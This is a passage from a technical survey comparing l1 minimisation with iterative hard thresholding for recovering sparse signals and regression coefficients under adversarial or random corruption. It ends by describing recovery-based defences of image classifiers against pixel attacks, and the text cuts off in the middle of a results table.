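| 1 | 0 (right) | 1.39 | second (wrong) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1.08 | first (right) | 1.52 |
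| 3 | 0 (right) | 2.07 | second (wrong) | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1 (wrong) | 1.29 | first (right) | 1.82 |

Each new coefficient estimate depends only on the previous corruption estimate, and each new corruption estimate depends only on the previous coefficient estimate, so the updates form two separate chains. One chain starts from the largest coefficient of y and converges to the correct values. The other starts from the largest entry of y, which is not the corrupted one, and settles on a wrong frequency and a wrong entry. However many iterations the defender runs, half of the output is right and the other half is wrong.

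In this example, a defender who updates the two halves in turn, starting with the coefficients, follows only the good chain. The same order goes wrong if the signal and the corruption swap roles, so that a corrupted entry of size √5 hides a coefficient of size 1.9.

This example shows that the condition for IHT cannot be extended from u < 1/9 to the uniqueness limit of u < 1/4 for every transform and length. Weighted l1 minimisation and weighted OMP both reach that limit for every exactly sparse signal. For exactly sparse signals in the worst case, l1 minimisation therefore has an advantage over IHT if the defender knows the ratio k/t well enough to choose the weight. Without the weight, neither method recovers every signal that the other does, since plain l1 minimisation fails on the bright line and IHT fails on the five-entry signal.

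## What happens on typical signals rather than the worst ones?

In the previous sections, the signals on which l1 minimisation or IHT fails all have specially arranged positions and values. Candès and Romberg, in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions*, instead added 60 sinusoids and 60 spikes at random positions in a signal of length 256, and unweighted l1 minimisation separated them exactly. Here k = t = 60, although the split comb rules out any worst-case guarantee at k = t = 8. They then ran 100 random trials at each sparsity for lengths 256, 512 and 1,024, and recovery kept working until k + t was close to n/2.

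### Why random positions avoid the comb

Let X be the block of F whose rows correspond to the t corrupted entries and whose columns correspond to the k large coefficients. The square of its largest singular value, ‖X‖², is the largest share of energy that any combination of those k wave patterns can place on the corrupted entries. If this share is 1, some nonzero combination of the patterns lies entirely on the corrupted entries, so even a defender who knew which entries were corrupted and which coefficients were large could not separate signal from corruption. If it is below 1, the columns of [F I] used by the signal and the corruption are linearly independent.

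For the Fourier transform, every entry of X has magnitude 1/√n, so the squared singular values always add up to kt/n. The comb makes all rows of X equal, so X has only one nonzero singular value. Its square is kt/n, which reaches 1 when k = t = √n. When the positions are random, the entries of X have different phases, and the same sum is spread over many singular values.

In *On the linear independence of spikes and sines*, Tropp (2007) measured this by averaging ‖X‖ over 100 random square blocks of each size. As n grows, the average approaches 2√(δ(1 − δ)), where δ is k/n = t/n. For n = 1,024 and k = t = 32, the largest share of energy is therefore about 12%, compared with 100% for the comb. The comb's spikes also need the right heights. Candès and Romberg report that if the spikes keep their positions but change their heights, the Fourier transform is almost always non-zero everywhere.

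### Theorems for random positions

Candès and Romberg prove that l1 minimisation recovers random mixtures of spikes and sinusoids. In their model each position and each frequency is in use independently at random, and all non-zero values have independent, uniformly random phases. For any β ≥ 1, recovery fails with probability of order (ln n)/n^β at most, provided the expected value of k + t is at most

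n/(8(β + 1) ln n),

apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows.

The proof uses the same dual certificate as the 2019 theorem for basis pursuit, whose entry at an unused column is a weighted sum of k + t signs. A worst-case guarantee has to limit the sum of the weights' absolute values, but random signs mostly cancel, so the weighted sum is typically only about as large as the Euclidean length of the list of weights. For an unused spike, the weights come from its overlaps with the k wave patterns, each of size 1/√n. The absolute overlaps sum to k/√n, but their Euclidean length is only √(k/n). Bounding the sum limits k to the order of √n, while bounding the length allows k to grow almost in proportion to n. The logarithm appears because the certificate must stay below 1 at all of the nearly 2n unused columns at once.

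With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1, the theorem covers about 2,260 coefficients and as many corrupted entries, whereas the classical worst-case condition covers just under 500 of each. The theorem does not apply to small images, because the model also assumes that the expected values of k and t are each at least 4(β + 1) ln n. At β = 1, this minimum is compatible with the theorem's upper limit only when n is above about 27,000, an image of roughly 164 by 164 pixels. The experiments succeeded at far smaller sizes. They also show a limit of the proof technique, because the certificate was valid only up to k + t of about n/5, less than half the range in which l1 minimisation worked.

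Candès and Romberg prove a similar result for other pairs of orthonormal bases, including spikes with the cosine transform. Their result replaces n with n/c, raises the logarithm to the power 5/2, and leaves the constant unspecified. They conjecture that the extra logarithms are unnecessary.

Tropp removes the logarithm but proves a weaker property. If both sets of positions are random and k + t is at most cn, for a small constant c that depends on ε, then ‖X‖² is below ½ except with probability exp(−n^(1/2−ε)). The result holds for any matrix that never increases a vector's length and has no entry larger than 1/√n. It establishes linear independence but does not show that l1 minimisation finds the true pair. Candès and Romberg's uniqueness argument needs only this independence and values drawn from a continuous distribution, so the two results together show that the true pair is the sparsest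 explanation with overwhelming probability, even when k and t grow in proportion to n.

### An adversary who chooses the positions

These theorems bound the fraction of cases in which recovery fails, so they guarantee little against an adversary who searches for such a case. If recovery fails for one in a million of the 80 million ways to place three corrupted pixels in a 28-by-28 image, random corruption will almost never cause a failure. But an adversary who can see the image may find one of the roughly 80 placements that do.

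The guarantees depend on whether the adversary chooses the corrupted positions before or after seeing which coefficients are large. An earlier theorem by Candès and Romberg, which Tropp restates, covers an oblivious adversary because it allows any fixed set of corrupted positions with random frequencies. For n = 1,000,000, it guarantees independence up to k + t of about 53,000, except with a probability of order (ln n)^(1/2)/n. If the adversary sees the frequencies first, one random set of frequencies has to work with every set of corrupted positions. Tropp gives such a theorem for up to n/3 frequencies, but it limits t to a small constant times n/(ln n)⁵. At n = 1,000,000, n/(ln n)⁵ is just under 2, so the theorem has no practical value at this size.

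Both theorems still assume random frequencies, but the large coefficients of a photograph are mostly at low frequencies. As in the prime-length example, a signal made of neighbouring frequencies can concentrate its energy on neighbouring entries. With n = 1,024, a signal made of 64 neighbouring frequencies can have more than 99.9% of its energy on 64 neighbouring entries, while Tropp's formula gives at most about 23% for random positions. An adversary can therefore erase almost all of such a signal by setting those 64 entries to zero.

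The adversary also benefits from choosing the values, because the l1 theorem relies on random phases to make the certificate small. Candès and Romberg leave open whether random positions alone would be enough.

### Phase transitions in ordinary compressed sensing

Most experiments that compare l1 minimisation with thresholding concern ordinary compressed sensing with uncorrupted data. A matrix with m rows and N columns, where m < N, measures a vector of length N with s non-zero entries. For a random matrix, successful recovery depends mainly on the measurement ratio m/N and the sparsity ratio s/m. The phase transition is the boundary in the plane of these two ratios where the probability of success drops from near 1 to near 0. The drop becomes steeper as the problem grows.

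*How little data is enough?* describes two boundaries that Donoho and Tanner calculated for l1 minimisation with Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent normal random numbers. The method recovers all s-sparse vectors below the strong boundary, which applies to worst-case signals, and almost all of them below the weak boundary, which applies to typical ones. Experiments with random vectors measure the weak boundary.

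The corruption problem corresponds to m = n, N = 2n and s = k + t, so its measurement ratio is ½. But [F I] is highly structured, so a boundary for random matrices is only a rough guide.

### Measured boundaries

Maleki and Donoho (2009), in *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, ran more than 90 million reconstructions to tune thresholding methods and find the boundary between success and failure for each. They used vectors with 800 entries, where the non-zero entries were +1 or −1, and matrices with random columns of length one. At each of 900 combinations of the two ratios, they ran 100 trials of up to 300 iterations. A trial succeeded if the error was at most 1% of the vector's Euclidean length, and they placed the boundary where half the trials succeeded.

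The tuned version of IHT does not need s as an input. It estimates the spread of the interference in each round and keeps entries above a tuned multiple of it. Soft thresholding also moves each surviving entry towards zero by the threshold. Two-stage thresholding adds a least-squares refit and a second thresholding step, and is essentially subspace pursuit with a built-in guess for s. The table gives the largest sparsity ratio s/m at which each tuned method succeeds half the time.

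| Measurement ratio m/N | Soft thresholding | IHT | Two-stage thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The theoretical boundary for l1 minimisation lies above all three, although Maleki and Donoho find the curves strikingly close. OMP performs about as well as IHT for measurement ratios below 0.7. At a measurement ratio of ½, the boundary for IHT is 0.30 with randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix, close to the 0.28 for random columns.

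In Candès and Romberg's experiments on corrupted entries, the l1 boundary was at a sparsity ratio of about 0.5 with the Fourier transform and about 0.4 with a random orthonormal basis, both well above 0.30. The two sets of experiments used different matrices and different distributions of values, so the comparison only suggests that l1 minimisation also does better on random corruption.

The proved ranges are far smaller than the measured ones. *Phase Transitions for Greedy Sparse Approximation Algorithms* (Blanchard, Cartis and colleagues, 2010) uses restricted isometry theorems to calculate how many measurements guarantee recovery of every sparse vector with a large Gaussian matrix. Even at the most favourable measurement ratio, the theorems require 317 measurements per non-zero entry for l1 minimisation, 907 for IHT, 3,124 for subspace pursuit and 4,923 for CoSaMP. In Maleki and Donoho's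 experiments, IHT needed about 3.6 at a measurement ratio of ½.

Some of this difference comes from requiring recovery of every vector rather than most, and some from loose proofs. The theorems' ranking of the algorithms is also a poor guide to typical performance. The theorems put IHT ahead of subspace pursuit, but two-stage thresholding, a near equivalent of subspace pursuit, beats IHT at every ratio in the table. Only the lead of l1 minimisation appears in both comparisons. The size of that lead in the theorems is out of date, because Blanchard and colleagues used an isometry threshold of 1/√8 for IHT, which later proofs raised to 0.618.

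### Why the sizes of the coefficients matter

When the signal is exactly sparse and there is no noise, the sizes of the non-zero entries do not affect whether l1 minimisation succeeds, because the dual certificate does not depend on them. Iterative hard thresholding keeps the largest entries at each step, so it can fail when a true entry is no larger than the interference from the others.

A vector whose non-zero entries all have size 1 is especially hard. In the first round, the interference at an empty position of a random matrix has a typical size of √(s/m). This is 0.53 for N = 800, m = 400 and s = 112, which is on the measured boundary for IHT. Interference then pushes the estimates at about 40 of the 688 empty positions above 1 in size, and those of about half the true entries below 1. If the entries have very different sizes, the largest ones stand out immediately. Once IHT has estimated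 them, subtracting their contribution lowers the interference and makes smaller entries easier to detect.

Maleki and Donoho also tried entries from uniform, double exponential and Cauchy distributions, and found that entries of equal magnitude were generally the worst case for all three thresholding methods. Blanchard and Tanner (2013), in *Performance Comparisons of Greedy Algorithms in Compressed Sensing*, confirmed this on much larger problems, often with vectors of length 2¹⁸ or 2²⁰. They tested a version of IHT with an adaptive step size and two methods that add least-squares refits. For Gaussian, sparse and subsampled cosine matrices, entries of ±1 gave lower recovery boundaries than uniform or normal entries.

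Not all fast iterative methods are this sensitive. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) reports that the distribution of sizes hardly affects the boundary for message passing, another iterative method.

An adversary who cannot choose the positions or signs of the corrupted entries may still be able to make IHT fail by choosing their sizes. In the five-entry example, IHT failed with a corruption of size 1.9, but it would detect one ten times larger in the first round and then recover the signal. Exact l1 minimisation succeeds at both sizes.

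### Speed and accuracy

Thresholding is attractive mainly because each round is simple. When Maleki and Donoho used a fast Fourier transform with N = 131,072, IHT took 18 seconds, two-stage thresholding took 5.6 seconds, and least-angle regression, a stepwise method closely related to l1 minimisation, took more than 900 seconds. The gap was much smaller for dense random matrices. At N = 10,000 with a measurement ratio of ½, the three methods took 130, 100 and 270 seconds, respectively. These timings are old, and Maleki and Donoho did not test the faster l1 solvers then appearing.

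IHT, the simplest of the thresholding methods, is often the fastest of them when the data are noisy. Blanchard and Tanner compared three thresholding methods, but no l1 solver, after adding noise whose l2 norm was typically one tenth of the measured signal's. IHT with an adaptive step took the least time over most of the range where any of the three worked.

A modern l1 solver can be faster than a thresholding method. *Iterative Thresholding Pursuit with Continuation for ℓ1-2-Regularized Sparse Recovery* (Wu, Dong and Yin, 2026) compared a new thresholding pursuit with FISTA, an accelerated gradient method for least squares with an l1 penalty. The new method replaces the l1 penalty with the l1 norm minus the l2 norm. Each round selects positions by thresholding, refits the values there by least squares, and accepts the refit only if it lowers the objective.

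The table shows results for ordinary compressed sensing with 1,024 unknowns, 512 measurements and 50 non-zero entries. Times and rounds are counted until the relative error falls below 1%.

| Matrix and noise level | FISTA | Thresholding pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, none | 0.033 s, 466 rounds | 0.053 s, 24 rounds |
| Gaussian, 0.001 | 0.025 s, 352 rounds | 0.044 s, 14 rounds |
| Cosine, none | 0.015 s, 423 rounds | 0.055 s, 25 rounds |
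| Cosine, 0.001 | 0.013 s, 307 rounds | 0.104 s, 13 rounds |

FISTA needed many more rounds than the pursuit but was faster in every case, because a gradient step takes much less time than a least-squares refit. The pursuit had the smaller final error. Without noise, its error fell to machine precision, while FISTA's stopped at 0.15% to 0.2%. With noise of 0.001 and a Gaussian matrix, the errors were almost equal, at 0.27% and 0.28%.

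Wu and colleagues also ran 100 trials at each of a range of measurement and sparsity ratios, and their method had the highest success rate throughout. This does not show that its recovery boundary is above that of exact l1 minimisation. A trial counted as a success only if the error fell below 1% within 800 rounds, and the l1 penalty in FISTA shrinks large entries, so a trial could also fail because of slow convergence or shrinkage.

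Their test on photographs is more relevant to image defences, because the wavelet coefficients of photographs have a tail of small values. With half as many random measurements as pixels, FISTA's mean squared error on one test image was 4.7 times the pursuit's. With 0.55 measurements per pixel, it was 1.3 times the pursuit's.

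## Does the comparison change when there are many redundant measurements?

In the previous sections the redundancy came entirely from sparsity. In regression it comes from taking more measurements than there are unknowns. The data are

y = Xw + e,

where w is a list of n unknowns, X is a known matrix with m rows, and e has at most t non-zero entries. Row xᵢ of X produces one response, yᵢ = xᵢ·w + eᵢ. If w is sparse, m can be smaller than n, but it must still be large compared with the number k of non-zero entries in w.

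With many redundant measurements, it is natural to measure an attack by the corrupted share α = t/m. A method's breakdown point is the share above which an adversary can make its error arbitrarily large. The theorems for [F I] cover a handful of corrupted entries in a small image, whereas here a method can tolerate a fixed share of corrupted responses however large m becomes. Most results are for a Gaussian X, whose entries are independent standard normal variables.

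### The limit for any method

No method can guarantee recovery of the true vector w when a data-dependent adversary controls half of the responses. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) point out in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* that the adversary can pick any other vector w′ and replace those responses with xᵢ·w′. Half of the data then fit w exactly and the other half fit w′.

For a finite number of measurements, the limit is slightly lower. Two vectors w and w′ can fit the same data if X(w − w′) has at most 2t non-zero entries. With a Gaussian X, a non-zero vector can be perpendicular to n − 1 rows but, with probability 1, not to n. So X(w − w′) has at least m − n + 1 non-zero entries, and w is uniquely determined exactly when t ≤ (m − n)/2. With 100 measurements of 20 unknowns, up to 40 responses can be corrupted. If w has at most k non-zero entries and 2k ≤ n, the same argument with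 2k in place of n gives t ≤ m/2 − k.

Halder and colleagues study which linear functions of w, such as a single entry or a sum of entries, have the same value in every explanation of the data. For a Gaussian X, they show that all linear functions do when t ≤ (m − n)/2, but only the zero function does when t is larger. This is because any n − 1 rows then leave one ambiguous direction, and these directions together span the whole space. In the example, the 41st corruption therefore rules out guaranteed recovery of even a single entry of w, or of any other nonzero linear function of w.

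Redundancy helps much less if each measurement repeats another instead of mixing the unknowns. Halder and colleagues drew 3,600 rows at random, with repetition, from a 512-point cosine transform, or about seven per unknown. Each row measures one cosine coefficient, which is safe from t corruptions only if more than 2t copies of its row are present. Only one coefficient was still safe at t = 8, and none were at t = 9. A Gaussian matrix of the same size allows exact recovery up to t = 1,544.

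An exhaustive search for the w with the fewest non-zero residuals yᵢ − xᵢ·w reaches the limit but takes far too long at realistic sizes.

### The breakdown point of l1 regression

l1 regression replaces the count of non-zero residuals by the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |y₁ − x₁·w′| + … + |yₘ − xₘ·w′| over all w′.

Statisticians call l1 minimisation of the residuals least absolute deviations. With one unknown and every xᵢ equal to 1, it gives the median of the responses, which stays within the range of the uncorrupted responses as long as fewer than half are corrupted. An adversary can do more damage when the rows are Gaussian, because a change in w shifts the predictions for some rows much more than for others.

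In *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, Karmalkar and Price (2019) calculate how much this leverage harms recovery. Suppose e is the only noise, and let v = w′ − w.

1. Moving from w to w′ raises the residual of each clean row from 0 to |xᵢ·v|. It lowers the residual of a corrupted row by at most |xᵢ·v|. So l1 regression returns w if, for every non-zero v, the clean rows have a larger total of |xᵢ·v| than the corrupted rows.
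2. For a Gaussian X with many rows, the numbers xᵢ·v are distributed like a normal variable Z times the length of v. The worst adversary corrupts the rows where |xᵢ·v| is largest, which are those with |Z| above some cut-off s.
3. The total above the cut-off is proportional to the integral of z·exp(−z²/2) from s to infinity, which is exp(−s²/2). The total below it is proportional to 1 − exp(−s²/2).
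4. The two totals are equal when exp(−s²/2) = ½, so s = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.177. A normal variable exceeds 1.177 in absolute value with probability 0.239.

In absolute value, the largest 23.9% of Gaussian residuals add up to as much as the other 76.1%. When the fraction α of corrupted measurements is below 23.9%, l1 regression recovers every w from every such corruption, with high probability over the draw of X, once m is a large enough multiple of n. The required multiple grows as α approaches 23.9%.

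The threshold is also tight. Above it, the adversary can set the responses with the largest |xᵢ·w| to zero. The vector w′ = 0 then has a smaller sum of absolute residuals than w, so l1 regression cannot return w. The adversary can move the answer as far as they like by aiming at a different w′ in the same way. Karmalkar and Price note that Dwork, McSherry and Talwar found the same threshold in 2007, in work on privacy, and showed that it is lower if the entries of X are random signs.

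For a sparse w, Karmalkar and Price minimise the same sum over vectors whose l1 norm is at most a chosen bound. The threshold stays at 0.239, and the number of measurements needed falls to order k·log(n/k). If every response also contains a small error, the error in the recovered w is at most a constant times the average size of those errors, and the constant grows as α nears the threshold. The defender doesn't need to estimate t, but the bound must be at least the l1 norm of w, and setting it too high adds to the error.

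Raising each residual to a power p below 1 before adding them up moves the threshold towards one half as p goes to zero. But this makes the problem non-convex, and Karmalkar and Price describe it as apparently NP-hard in general.

### TORRENT: discarding the measurements that fit worst

Bhatia and colleagues apply hard thresholding to the responses. Their method, TORRENT (Thresholding Operator-based Robust Regression Method), starts with every row in an active set and repeats two steps:

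1. Fit w by least squares on the active rows.
2. Compute all m residuals and make the (1 − β)m rows with the smallest ones the new active set.

The user chooses the discarded share β, which must be at least α. Discarding the largest residuals amounts to treating them as the corruption, so TORRENT resembles the half of IHT that estimates e, except that it refits w fully instead of taking a gradient step. One variant reduces computation by taking only a gradient step, and a hybrid refits fully once the active set is stable. For a sparse w, another variant uses IHT for the fit.

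The convergence proof follows the corruption that remains in the active set. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of X_SᵀX_S over all sets S of βm rows, let λ be the smallest eigenvalue over all sets of (1 − β)m rows, and let ρ = Λ/λ. If the remaining corruption has length a before a round and a′ after it, then

a′² ≤ ρ²a² + 2ρaa′.

This holds because the least-squares error comes only from the remaining corruption and the new active rows fit at least as well as the clean rows. Solving the quadratic gives a′ ≤ (1 + √2)ρa, so TORRENT converges to the exact w if (1 + √2)Λ < λ. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a Gaussian X satisfies this condition with high probability when β is below 1/65 (about 1.5%).

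Comparing 23.9% with 1.5% would be misleading, because 0.239 is the exact threshold for l1 regression, while 1/65 is just the level that one proof guarantees. The condition used in that proof allows more corruption when m/n is large. As m/n grows, Λ/m approaches the share of a normal variable's second moment that comes from the fraction β of values largest in magnitude, and λ/m approaches the remaining share. The condition then holds if the first share is below 1/(2 + √2), or 29.3%, which means β can be up to about 5.4%. Proofs of this kind often give low constants. For example, *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves that a later iterative method tolerates a data-dependent adversary up to a corrupted share of 0.0036.

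### Which method breaks first?

Karmalkar and Price tested both methods on the attack that defeats l1 regression. They used 1,000 measurements of a single unknown, w = 100, and set the largest responses to zero. l1 regression failed when 23.9% of the measurements were corrupted, as predicted. TORRENT failed at a lower fraction than l1 regression, but one still much higher than 1/65.

With unlimited data, we can calculate where TORRENT starts to fail. Let T be the share of the total of xᵢ² that comes from corrupted rows. The first least-squares fit is (1 − T)w, which leaves residuals of size T|xᵢw| on clean rows and (1 − T)|xᵢw| on corrupted ones. If T is below ½, every corrupted row has a larger residual than every clean row, and the second fit is exact. This holds up to α = 12.4%. Above that, TORRENT initially discards some clean rows and keeps some corrupted ones, though later rounds can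 still correct this. Repeating the calculation round by round, with β = α, gives exact recovery at α = 20% and failure at 21%.

The same attack works along the direction of w when there are many unknowns. With β = α, TORRENT's breakdown point for Gaussian data therefore lies between 5.4% and 21%, so l1 regression tolerates a larger worst-case attack. Unlike the comparison between the two 2019 theorems for [F I], this conclusion is based on an attack that defeats TORRENT but not l1 regression.

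### Random corruption and the joint l1 program

In the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, TORRENT recovered w from more corruption than its l1 competitor over 100 trials per setting. But the corruption was random rather than adversarial, with random positions and random values up to five times the largest clean response. In the sparse experiments, the l1 method failed once more than half of the responses were corrupted, while TORRENT recovered w at 70%. The limit of one half does not apply here, since random corruptions are not all consistent with one rival w′.

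The l1 competitor was also not l1 regression. It was the joint program

minimise ‖w′‖₁ + λ‖e′‖₁ subject to Xw′ + e′ = y,

which is weighted basis pursuit with X in place of F. l1 regression puts no penalty on w. The penalty is useful when w is sparse, but in the experiments with few unknowns w was a random vector with no zeros to exploit. For a large enough λ, the joint program has the same solution as l1 regression whenever the latter recovers w exactly, so the result also depends on which values of λ the search covered.

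The joint program has weaker guarantees. According to Karmalkar and Price, the first analysis, with λ = 1, allowed a corrupted share of about 1/log n. Li's later theorem allows a constant share, which Karmalkar and Price estimate from the proof to be below 1%. They suspect that the joint program's true breakdown point is not close to 0.239 either.

When Bhatia and colleagues made the corruptions larger, TORRENT's error fell, because large outliers are easier to spot, but the l1 solver's error rose. That rise probably comes from the solver. An exact l1 solution should not get worse as the corruptions grow, since a dual certificate depends on their signs and not on their sizes.

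With 50,000 unknowns and about 40% of the responses corrupted, the hybrid version of TORRENT was more than 20 times as fast as the best l1 solver tested. On a problem where the columns of X had very different scales, it was about 50 times as fast. In the sparse experiments, TORRENT identified the clean rows in 5 rounds, while the l1 solver needed around 250.

### Combining the l1 loss with hard thresholding

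Xu and colleagues' January 2026 method combines the two ideas by using thresholding with the same loss as l1 regression. They tested the graded version described earlier, which does not need k, and a faster version that does. The table gives success rates over 100 trials with 1,000 Gaussian measurements of 5,000 unknowns, ten of them non-zero. The baseline is projected subgradient descent, an earlier thresholding method for the same loss.

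| Corrupted share | Subgradient descent | New method, k known | Graded version, k unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

At 50% corruption, the three methods took 9.6, 1.6 and 4.5 seconds, respectively. The two new versions succeeded at least 99% of the time in every setting with 5 or 10 non-zero entries.

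These outliers were very easy to recognise. They had random positions and a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 0.003 for clean responses. The clean responses were this small because the entries of X were scaled down to a standard deviation of 1/1,000. Xu and colleagues did not test l1 regression or the joint program, so the results do not show whether thresholding w works better than bounding its l1 norm.

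### Corruption chosen without seeing the data

Against an oblivious adversary, l1 regression can tolerate far more than 23.9% corruption. Suppose again that w′ = w + v. Each clean row adds |xᵢ·v| to the loss. A corrupted row changes the loss by at least −sign(eᵢ)·(xᵢ·v), and because the signs don't depend on the rows, these terms mostly cancel.

For v of length 1, the corrupted rows can lower the l1 objective by only about √(αmn), whatever the direction of v. The clean rows raise it by roughly 0.8(1 − α)m. With 10,000 measurements of 100 unknowns and 80% of the responses corrupted, the corrupted rows lower the objective by at most about 900 and the clean rows raise it by at least about 1,100 in any direction, so l1 regression recovers w exactly. As m/n grows, the share of corrupted responses that l1 regression can tolerate approaches 100%.

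The joint program can reach nearly 100% as well. Karmalkar and Price cite a 2013 theorem by Nguyen and Tran that covers corruptions in random positions when the signal's signs are also random.

Plain thresholding does not tolerate that much corruption. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) proves that a fixed rule like TORRENT's can get stuck on a wrong answer when most responses are corrupted. The paper's method, AdaCRR, chooses a new threshold in each round and adds randomness to escape such wrong answers. For Gaussian rows, it tolerates a corrupted share of up to 1 − C/log log m, for some constant C. That limit approaches 1 very slowly. With C = 1 and a million measurements, it is 62%. A variant of the guarantee, with a slightly larger error, replaces log log m with log m, which would give 93% for the same values.

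AdaCRR is also consistent, meaning its error tends to zero as m grows, even if every response contains ordinary random noise. No method can achieve this against a data-dependent adversary, who can always cause an error of the order of α times the noise level. Huber regression, a convex method that squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones, is also consistent under oblivious corruption, but its existing analysis requires on the order of n² measurements. In the experiments of Suggala and colleagues, AdaCRR was up to 100 times as fast as Huber regression.

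### Corrupted rows of X

All these results assume that X is correct. If the adversary can also change the rows of X, corrupting a single row can make both l1 regression and TORRENT fail. Suppose there is one unknown with true value 1, 99 clean measurements with xᵢ = 1 and yᵢ = 1, and one false measurement with x = 1,000 and y = 0. The true value gives a total absolute residual of 1,000, while the value 0 gives only 99, so l1 regression returns 0. TORRENT's first least-squares fit is about 0.0001. The false measurement then has a residual of about 0.1 and the clean ones have residuals of about 1, so TORRENT keeps the false measurement and discards a clean one in this and every later round.

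*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time method that withstands corruption of both rows and responses. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gave a method for Gaussian rows with nearly optimal error when their covariance is known to be the identity. Both guarantees are for small shares of corrupted data. When Karmalkar and Price ran the second method on their one-unknown attack, which changes only responses, it failed at 23.9% corruption, the same level as l1 regression.

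Another approach is to filter out suspicious rows and then run an ordinary robust method. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) analyses l1 regression as the second step. L1 regression has worse error bounds than the alternatives, but it has no parameters to tune, and its estimate is a safe starting point for least trimmed squares to refine. Least trimmed squares is a thresholding method that, like TORRENT, fits only the rows with the smallest residuals.

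*Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) handles an oblivious and a data-dependent adversary at once when w is sparse. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that the best trade-off between measurements, robustness and error is still unknown, even for Gaussian rows with unknown covariance.

### Is there an efficient method that reaches one half?

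Classical statistics has estimators with a breakdown point of one half, but all known ones take time exponential in the number of unknowns. Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time method can tolerate every share of corrupted measurements below one half, and the question still appears to be open for a data-dependent adversary.

The closest result is in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019). For any fixed share a of clean measurements, however small, its algorithm returns a list of order 1/a candidates, at least one of which is close to w. It also tolerates corrupted rows. If more than half of the measurements are clean, a defender could pick the candidate that fits the most rows.

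However, the theorem assumes that the clean rows are a random Gaussian sample, whereas an adversary who sees the data chooses which rows stay clean. The running time is also impractical. It is polynomial, but for accuracy η the exponent is of order 1/(a⁸η⁸), which is in the tens of billions for a = ½ and η = 0.1. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the approach to other distributions, again with enormous exponents. For the simpler problem of estimating a mean, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) achieves the best possible error, up to constants, for corrupted shares up to one half.

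One condition in Xu and colleagues' theorem also allows the corrupted share to be close to one half. But a second condition, on the step size, depends on how many corrupted responses have small residuals. In their worked examples, such responses make up 0.1% of all measurements, and the corrupted share is at most 20%. An adversary could violate the step-size condition by making many corruptions too small to stand out.

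### Measurements that keep only a sign

In one-bit compressed sensing, each response is the sign of xᵢ·w, so the data determine the direction of w but not its length. The adversary can flip signs but not insert large values. Binary IHT adapts hard thresholding to this case. In each round, it corrects the estimate using the rows where the predicted sign is wrong, then keeps the k largest entries.

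*On the Role of Normalization in Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding* (Mazumdar and Mukherjee, 2026) proves that when no signs are corrupted, the original algorithm reaches accuracy ε from about k/ε measurements, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence. If the adversary flips a share τ of the signs, the algorithm's error after a few iterations is still within roughly ε + √(ετ) + τ√(log(1/τ)), up to constants.

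But the estimate may not stay there. Suppose there is a single unknown and its true sign is positive. While the estimate is positive, the clean rows contribute nothing, but each flipped row lowers it by the same amount every round. With 1% of the signs flipped, an estimate that starts at 1 falls by about 0.02 per round and becomes negative after about 50 rounds. The clean rows then raise it to nearly 2, and the decline begins again. Mazumdar and Mukherjee prove that, with one unknown, a single flipped sign among clean ones is enough to make the estimate keep changing sign forever.

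Rescaling the estimate to length 1 after every round fixes the problem in this example, because it keeps the decline from accumulating. Alternatively, a defender who knows a bound on τ can stop after a fixed number of rounds. With either fix, thresholding has the better proved guarantee in this setting, because the corresponding result that Mazumdar and Mukherjee cite for a convex program with flipped signs requires about k/ε¹² measurements.

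## How have the two methods been used to defend image classifiers?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. In an l0 attack on an image, the attacker changes a limited number of pixels but can change each one as far as the image format allows, so the corruption is sparse and the size of each error is capped. Most tests of recovery defences used two such attacks. In the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), the attacker uses the network's derivatives to find the pixels whose alteration would most raise the score of a wrong label. In the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack, the attacker searches for the smallest set of pixels that can be altered to change the label.

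### Recover first, then classify

Bafna and colleagues proposed the following defence:

1. Reduce every training image to its k largest cosine coefficients, turn these back into an image, and train the classifier on the results.
2. When a new image arrives, run IHT to estimate the k largest coefficients of the clean image behind it.
3. Turn the estimate back into an image and classify that.

Step 1 is needed because the recovery theorems guarantee only the k largest coefficients, so the classifier has to work without the smaller ones. This has little effect on accuracy for small images. Training on reduced images lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Both datasets contain 28-by-28 greyscale images in ten classes.

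### Results for iterative hard thresholding

The tests used a small convolutional network, with k = 40 for digits and k = 35 for clothing. The attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the percentage of images that the network labelled correctly under JSMA. Without an attack, the network labelled 98.7% of digits and 88.5% of clothing images correctly.

| Pixels changed | Digits, attacked | Digits, recovered | Clothing, attacked | Clothing, recovered |
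|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| 10 | 83.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 86.9 |
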